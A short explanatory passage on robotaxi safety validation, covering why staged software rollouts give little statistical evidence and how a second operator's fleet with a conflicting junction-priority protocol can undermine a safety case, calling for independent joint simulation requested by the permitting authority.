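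A software update can affect any safety claim. The company could install it in 50 of its 1,000 cars first, so that a bad update doesn't stop the whole fleet. But those cars would drive only 70,000 miles in two weeks. If they had the school-bus fault and were cited for it at the same rate as Waymo's cars, the chance of even one citation in that time would be about 5%. The company therefore has to repeat its scenario tests before the update reaches any passengers.

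Another operator's arrival can invalidate the safety case even if the company has changed nothing. If a competitor brings 500 robotaxis to the city, they can form 500,000 pairs with the company's 1,000 cars, none of which were included in the company's trial. That is slightly more than the 499,500 pairs within the company's own fleet.

The two companies may also have protocols that work separately but not together. Suppose one company's cars let the lower registration number go first at a junction, and the other's let the car on the right go first. When a car from each company meets at a junction, both may conclude that they have priority, or both may conclude that they have to wait. Neither company can discover this conflict by testing only its own cars, but an independent laboratory could run both programs in one simulation without showing either company the other's code. The authority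 that issues the second permit is in the best position to ask for that test, because it knows about the new fleet before the cars arrive.
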